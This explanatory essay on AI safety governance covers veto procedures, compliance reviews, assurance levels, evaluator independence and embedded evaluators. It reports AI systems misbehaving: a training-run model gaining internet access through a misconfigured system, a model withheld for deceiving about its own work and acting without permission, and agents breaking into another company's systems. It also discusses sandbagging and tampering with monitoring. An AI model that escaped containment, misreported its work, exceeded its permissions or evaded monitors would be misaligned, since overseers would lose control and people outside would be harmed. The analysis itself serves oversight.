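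The procedure is demanding on paper because any reviewer can veto a run. The team has to persuade all of them, as a prosecutor has to persuade every member of a jury that must be unanimous. But a jury is also given a standard of proof, and the guidelines, as reported, do not specify how sure reviewers should be. One might veto a run over a 5% risk that another would accept. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

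By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

### The case against

The most common objection is that nobody can prove the absence of danger. Some supporters of the stricter burden largely concede this. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which places the burden on developers, accepts that complete proof is unlikely in some domains, and *Taking control* admits that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

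The objection is weaker against a standard that does not require certainty. English prosecutors regularly disprove self-defence without ruling out every conceivable story. Similarly, a safety case has to show only that a system is "acceptably safe", in the words of Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). But for rare harms, even showing acceptable safety may require more clean results than any developer can collect.

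A developer can respond by showing that a model cannot reach a network, rather than that it would never attack one. OpenAI relies heavily on such containment during training because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Engineers can test a barrier more directly than a model's disposition, though they can be wrong about barriers too. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured system for looking up web addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

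A strict burden could also keep useful systems off the market for a long time. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of ways a reactor core could be damaged, and drug regulators look at effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI could contribute to a much wider range of harms, and the systems that cause the most concern do not exist yet, so they have no accident statistics.

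*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that an affirmative burden could encourage developers to release models in phases and compete to produce better safety cases. That seems plausible for companies selling to cautious businesses, but the paper presents it only as a belief.

Karnofsky also points out that people can use the demand for proof against regulation. Some want to delay AI until risk management is mature, while others cite its immaturity as a reason to delay regulation and let AI development continue. A regulator that must quantify a catastrophe before acting faces the same lack of data as a developer that must rule one out, so whoever bears the burden of proof is likely to be stuck.

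Karnofsky instead proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them through use, as they do with products. Critics would then ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions, instead of faulting the first version for lack of rigour. This would produce rules sooner than waiting for the science. But a company can also weaken a commitment when revising it, and has most reason to do so when keeping it becomes expensive.

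### When a developer misses the bar

A litigant who fails to meet the burden of proof loses whether or not she agrees, but a developer under a voluntary framework decides the consequences of its own failure. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

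Developers do sometimes stop. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the release was cancelled because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Both reasons compare the model with its predecessor. Requiring a model to be no worse than its predecessor is an easy standard to apply, but it is only as reliable as the evidence that the predecessor was safe enough.

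A developer can change its own thresholds. OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework came as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI says the changes tighten the framework, but a developer that redefines a threshold while a model is approaching it still creates the problem that pre-registration is meant to prevent.

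In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

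The decision rule shows why competition has this effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model, and that a second such model would add no further harm. Holding back would then prevent only a twentieth of the expected harm, so the level of risk at which the developer would hold back would rise from 1% to about 17%. If two developers both reason this way about a 9.3% risk, both will release, although each would have held back alone.

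Common rules could remove this excuse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed capability threshold. To cross the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

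## How is a compliance review of an AI developer carried out?

Suppose the developer in the invented case hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its own safety framework over the past year. Homewood and colleagues describe how such a review could be carried out, from the choice of reviewer to the company's response. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised such reviews, but there was no practical guidance for them. The design therefore draws on other industries, not on experience with AI developers.

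### What the contract settles

No existing profession is fully suited to reviewing an AI developer's compliance. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm, using their own judgment. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) score low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing people and can offer legal privilege. Homewood and colleagues count privilege as an advantage, but it could also keep the findings from everyone else. For a more ambitious review, they suggest a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm as its subcontractor. This costs more to arrange and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

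The contract also needs to settle what happens if the developer fails. The developer could promise no delay, to delay certain actions (such as its next release) until it has fixed failures in key areas, or to delay them until it has fixed every failure. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the developer define the actions and key areas before the review starts, so that it can't decide after a bad finding that the area was not so important. Their design still lets the developer act only on the findings it agrees with, which weakens the promise considerably.

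### What the reviewer can see

Suppose the framework commits the developer to keeping its safety case accurate after release, and staff are expected to meet after each release to check that the case still applies. How much the reviewer can learn about these meetings depends on which of four tiers of information she receives.

Structural information covers how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers and interviews with executives. The reviewer could learn from these that two people are in charge of the safety case, but probably not whether they ever met. This tier is easy to provide and exposes few secrets.

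Procedural information shows how the company puts its intentions into practice. It includes process documents, internal reports, request tickets and approval emails. The reviewer could use these records to check whether each meeting has minutes. But minutes don't show how seriously people took the discussion, and staff who expect the reviewer to read their messages may have awkward conversations elsewhere.

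Operational information shows the reviewer how the work is really done. To get it, she interviews staff, sits in on meetings and follows a piece of work from start to finish. She might hear that the meeting usually lasts five minutes and that nobody opens the safety case. Gathering this information takes a lot of staff time and may reveal security details that the company never wrote down.

Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, system logs, monitoring tools and access to the models. She could use it to confirm that the version on sale is not version B, the one the developer tested. This tier is the most sensitive, and she may need specialists and a lot of computing power to use it. She would still need the other tiers to find out why nobody at the company had noticed the mismatch.

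### Turning a promise into something testable

The easiest method is to grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can readily compare the grades with the policy. But many commitments are vague. If a company promises to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's abilities, one email to one professor might count as external feedback.

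A second method is to rate how mature the company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds. At level 1 of 5, the company makes few or no forecasts. At level 3, which is often the target, it consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best forecasters. The ratings show a company how to improve, but somebody must define several levels for every process. Homewood and colleagues conclude that this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, since the review needs only the level that counts as a pass.

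The third method is to break each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures that reduce a risk. For the objective of keeping the safety case accurate, the paper lists five mock controls:

- two named people monitor the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
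- staff review the threats every quarter;
- staff hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective. Suppose she draws the last one. The developer made 40 releases during the year, counting small updates and versions for particular customers. Before she looks at the records, she decides that a meeting counts if there are minutes from within two weeks of the release that name the version. She picks ten releases at random and finds minutes for nine. Her working paper records the exception:

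> To check that a meeting followed each release, the reviewer sampled 10 of the 40 releases and found one exception. The exception is the April release, the version now on sale, which has no minutes. The product manager remembers discussing it with a colleague by phone, but the colleague does not. The safety case still describes version B, which had two weeks less training than the version on sale.

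The developer may have missed many more than four of the 40 meetings, even though the reviewer found only one exception in ten. If it had missed 14, a random sample of ten would still contain at most one exception about 6% of the time, so she cannot rule out 14 at the usual 95% confidence level. She should now check the other 30 releases. With only 40, she could have checked them all from the start, but for thousands of tickets or alarms she would have to rely on a sample.

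The paper's example marks each control "yes" or "no", with no obvious way to record one that was followed nine times out of ten. The reviewer therefore has to decide beforehand how many exceptions she will tolerate, and whether missing a meeting about the main product is worse than missing one about a minor fix.

Controls make vague promises easier to test, but the developer, or a firm it hires, writes them and could turn a demanding objective into five easy tasks. Staff could hold the April meeting, file the minutes and never mention the extra training. The control would then pass even though the safety case was wrong. A careful reviewer would sometimes test the objective directly, here by comparing the safety case with the version on sale.

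### Three sizes of review

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, though companies can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
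| Method | Grade the policy as written | A few controls for key commitments | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What customers, industry bodies and government learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Response to failures | No delays | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
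| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The paper considers the first two packages achievable for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist package would probably not uncover the missing April meeting, because the reviewer would see only high-level documents. If she did find it, the company would not have to tell anyone or change its plans. The choices also depend on each other. For example, paying for AI specialists or writing detailed controls is of little use if the reviewer will see only organisation charts and board minutes.

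### How sure is the reviewer?

Accountants generally offer two levels of assurance. In an audit, they gather enough evidence to give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and they state an opinion that the accounts are fair. In a review, which is less thorough, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't make sense. This gives limited assurance, and they report only that they noticed nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

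Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety in general, which may cover the quality of its safeguards as well as its compliance.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents. Auditors run their own tests and interview key staff. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Ready |
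| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff in several departments. | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
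| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, with authority to examine anything. Auditors monitor continuously and review major decisions as they happen. | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and test hardware. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

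In a sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors "found no evidence" that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is similar to what accountants call limited assurance, and how reassuring it is depends on how thoroughly the auditors searched. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is a positive statement that the auditors repeated the company's tests themselves and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

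In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor could run her own tests on version B but might have to accept the developer's word that the version on sale is equivalent. An AAL-2 auditor would check whether the two were the same model and examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. The 300 failures would be more reassuring after the AAL-2 audit, even if neither auditor found anything wrong.

An accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. A developer may protect its public product well but have a riskier internal model with wider permissions, or store its model weights insecurely. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, although auditors mostly cannot do this at AAL-1.

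Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) described the first level, AAL-1, as similar to the outside evaluations that developers already used when the scale appeared. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

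The period in which AAL-2 was expected to become feasible has passed, but no developer appears to have published an audit at that level, though a confidential one may exist. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, who founded the institute, mentioned plans for pilot audits but did not want AVERI to become mainly an auditor. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors are the closest thing to progress because they may allow more access than AAL-1 requires, but they are not completed audits. The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were uncertain from the start and depended on significant investment beginning soon.

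### Why findings expire

The reviewer of an AI developer examines products that may change while she is writing her report, whereas a financial auditor examines a year that is already over. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model stays the same. The developer may give it a new tool, loosen a filter, add memory or change how requests are routed between models.

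An annual review is frequent enough for matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but not for the model itself. If the reviewer in the invented case finished in March, her findings about version B would be out of date by April.

The proposed solution is to check each part of the company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour that can change from day to day.

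If a change broke one of the conditions recorded with a finding, such as the model version or the safety settings, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone reviewed it again. Brundage and colleagues point out that information security and aviation already work in a similar way. In aviation, for example, an organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

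In the invented case, the finding might read "valid for version B with web search, until further training or a new tool". The two extra weeks of training would have invalidated the finding before release. The developer could then repeat some of the tests on the new version, or sell that version without claiming the old result applied.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a review. Reviewers will never finish if the threshold is too low, but a high threshold could let a developer make ten small updates that each fall below it and add up to a very different system. Comparing each update with the version the auditor last reviewed, rather than with the previous update, would catch this cumulative change. It also matters who decides that a trigger has occurred. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, which works only if the company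 notices the changes and reports them honestly. Automated monitoring makes auditors less dependent on the company for this information.

Homewood and colleagues see another benefit in event-triggered reviews. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, so it helps to hold one just before a release, when mistakes matter most. But the review might then delay the release, which companies are likely to resist.

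### Cost, leaks and delay

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers could easily afford this, but smaller ones might struggle because some costs don't fall when the review is narrower. Homewood and colleagues also count the time of managers, lawyers and interviewed staff as a cost. They suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the reviewer and carry out an internal review first, so that the reviewer doesn't spend expensive hours on problems the company could have found itself.

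Leaks are a more serious concern. A reviewer may learn how the company protects its model weights, which would help a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but third parties include many kinds of outsider besides reviewers. Their main example is the theft of Capital One's customer data by an Amazon Web Services insider, who they say found the weakness during a compliance review. American prosecutors said instead that a former Amazon employee found it with a scanning tool she had built, so the case may not involve a reviewer.

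Companies can reduce the risk by recording every file the reviewer opens, requiring her to work on their premises, and dividing the most sensitive material among members of her team. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security under similar conditions. A review may also improve security by finding weaknesses before a thief does. A company could still use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing records. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the reviewer draw an adverse inference, meaning she assumes the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

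Speed is harder to deal with, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a developer may release another model before it is over. Reviewing the organisation separately from the model helps, since the auditor doesn't have to relearn how the company makes decisions for each model. But dangerous-capability tests take time however well the auditor knows the company, and a rival may release a model without waiting for its own audit.

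Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other American agencies in April 2026, banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but they may start sooner if there is an urgent business need. In that case, they should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of customers while the review continues. A limited release makes more sense when the developer can notice and stop the possible harms than when one customer could cause a catastrophe.

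### Challenge from inside

That guidance mostly covers statistical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. It is a useful precedent mainly for its idea of "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. The experts need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about the change.

In the invented case, the engineer who thought four days of work on the prompts was too little had the expertise but lacked the standing, because her team leader could simply disagree. An outside reviewer is more independent but may also have no power over the release. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs come closer to effective challenge by giving several senior leaders a veto, though they all work for the company.

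The precedent has limited force. The Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the new guidance replaced the 2011 version. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the new guidance. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, although the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. AI developers can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but the guidance does not bind them.

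An AI developer needs people inside the company who can challenge a decision, even when outsiders also review it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside review can't replace them because internal teams know their systems best. The forum represents leading AI developers, which have an interest in keeping control of the process, but the point seems right. An outsider who visits for six weeks will not hear most of the conversations in which staff decide what to test.

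The forum describes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. The last is useful, but it is not a check on the developer, so a system card that lists a biologist among its outside assessors should say whether she reviewed a test or only helped design it.

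### Does it mean anything to pass a review of a weak policy?

A developer can pass a compliance review because its policy promises very little. The strongest of the twelve safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed earned only about a third of the marks, so a company could have followed it perfectly and still lacked most of the practices the researchers were looking for. G42 scored 90% for its commitment to external review because it promised annual audits of whether it complied with its framework. Anthropic scored 75%, losing marks for limiting the review to procedural compliance. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Several companies have since rewritten their policies.

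Passing a compliance review still provides some information. A company that keeps modest promises is more likely to keep stricter ones than a company that ignores its own policy, and its board learns from the review whether staff follow instructions. Some developers also decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at what their competitors release, so evidence that a competitor kept its safeguards in place removes one reason to relax their own.

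Compliance reviews may reward weak policies. Suppose one developer promises to test every release for ten days and once stops after nine, while another promises to "consider testing where appropriate" and does almost none. The first developer fails its review, while the second passes. If customers see only the results, the first developer has a good reason to make its policy vaguer next year.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments too vague to test. If that list appeared next to the result, the second developer's pass would look much less impressive. Customers would still need an adequacy review to find out whether ten days of testing is enough.

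## What makes a reviewer independent?

A developer can get an easy pass by writing a vague policy or by hiring a reviewer who doesn't want to fail it. The developer in the invented case chose and paid the reviewer who found the missing April minutes. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to limit what she looks at, edit her report and offer her a job. She may be honest, but her readers can't check that. For the same reason, financial auditing has separate rules for each kind of pressure.

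### The rules auditors follow

Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm must normally stop auditing a listed company that has supplied more than 15% of the firm's fees for five years in a row. American law also bans auditors from selling their audit clients some services, such as bookkeeping, partly because the auditors would end up checking their own work. Congress passed that ban after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

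The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, proposes similar conditions. Evaluators would have no other significant business with the developers they assess and would refuse any payment that depends on the findings. The 15% limit would be harder to apply to AI evaluators, because one that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each.

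A reviewer's independence also depends on who chooses it. In the United States, a board committee with no executives on it hires a listed company's auditor. If the company changes auditors, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, which makes it riskier to shop for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to discourage the same practice among AI developers. If every auditor insists on the same access and right to publish, a developer gains less by going elsewhere.

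Professional standards limit the client's control over the scope of an audit. If a client stops a financial auditor from examining something important, she has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would let AI auditors choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. If the contract in the invented case had covered only whether staff held their meetings, the reviewer could have reported the missing minutes but not that the safety case described the wrong version of the model.

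American law prohibits a listed company's officers from misleading or coercing its auditor. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Evaluators also need enough time to use that access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its public release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days.

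A listed company has to publish its auditor's signed report with its accounts and can't remove the parts it dislikes. The letter's signatories would allow an AI developer to redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

The last source of pressure is the reviewer's next job. An American audit firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that someone who has just left OpenAI could not immediately audit it. Because the field is so small, this would exclude some of the people who know most about how OpenAI's models work.

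### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and is the closest thing AI evaluators have to an auditors' ethics code. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and they publish their answers to a checklist about the conditions of the evaluation and their conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Readers of SecureBio's disclosure could therefore compare the short time it had with the time the standard envisages.

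The forum's chair works for Transluce, an evaluator that now assesses OpenAI, so some of the people who wrote the rules also work under them. This is common in professions, but it makes outside criticism more valuable. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the standard's main provisions on independence and argues that they are full of loopholes.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. These provisions prohibit control by the developer but require only disclosure for most other conflicts.

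The word "simultaneously" in the question about jobs leaves out people who have just quit, have finished a consulting contract or are weighing an offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It appears to have volunteered the information about the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, but a less forthcoming evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning them.

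Another gap concerns investments by competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not prevent the assessment. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

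Bak-Coleman's examples are evidence of relationships but not of biased findings, and an honest evaluator might disclose all of them under the general duty in section 2.4. But people tend to disclose only what they are specifically asked about. The forum could elicit some of the disclosures that might otherwise be missed by asking about the past four years and any job talks in progress.

Evaluators want AI companies to invite them back, and no checklist can remove that incentive. In a report, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models, and its access to products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Evaluators also told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI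 from killing us all. No pressure*.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field of evaluators both companies were relying on as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with open questions about who should fund them and whom they should report to.

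In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced on 18 September that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. The evaluators would watch models during training, talk directly to staff and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic noted that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

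The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter the same day with more than 100 signatories, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported more than 200. On its face, the Accenture partnership fails the letter's first condition, because Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly, although it said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

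Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing fees removes one conflict, but the evaluator then depends on donors, who may have interests of their own.

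OpenAI had already run a small pilot review. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions.

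The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are better in this respect, at least for Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

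Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer in the invented case told an evaluator that nobody at the post-release meetings ever opened the safety case. There would probably be no document to prove it. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could report that the developer had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited her conclusions, but she couldn't publish the remark. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified rumors, but it also makes it hard to report when practice differs from policy.

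Many safety researchers thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

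Goodfire's role also raises the self-review problem. ITPro reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training runs for debugging and alignment, and that its "primary audience" will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. If Goodfire later had to judge whether that training was safe, it would partly be judging its own advice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who will talk to her. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the summer's attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

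Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

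OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

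Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for cutting ties with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was among the assessors it named in November. The researchers also worried that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator would help both sides.

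### A market of private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license private firms to do this work. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has a similar plan. The government would set safety outcomes, such as a limit on some kind of harm, and license independent verification organisations to certify developers that meet them. Developers who opted in would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients missed the outcomes could lose its licence.

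The case for competing verifiers is that officials are unlikely to keep up with the technology well enough to write detailed tests for every new model, whereas competing firms would have a reason to find better tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices. California has since passed a law on standards for verifiers.

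In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl argues that a market for AI verifiers would reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings were distant and small, while a strict agency would lose business at once. AI verifiers would similarly compete on speed and cost while meeting the minimum standard.

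Scholl adds that buyers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a business buying an AI system might prefer a lightly checked one with more features, because other people would bear much of the harm. Hadfield and Clark's plan would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties without ending the relationship. Fathom's plan lacks this feature, and a verifier that can only withdraw its certificate loses a client each time it does so.

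The comparison fits in a way Scholl doesn't mention. Before 2008, many financial rules treated highly rated assets more favourably, so a top rating was worth having even if it was wrong. A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits would also be worth having even if it were wrong.

The rarity of catastrophes would make the problem worse. Suppose the government wants the risk of a disaster kept below 1 in 100,000 a year, and a careless verifier lets its clients run a combined risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of 50 years without a disaster would be 0.999^50, or about 95%. If none occurred, a government that judged only by outcomes would have no reason to revoke the verifier's licence, whereas loan defaults did eventually expose the rating agencies.

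The comparison fits the nonprofits less well because they take no fees that a developer could withdraw. But they can still lose access to models, and developers have more bargaining power when there are few of them and many groups want to study their models.

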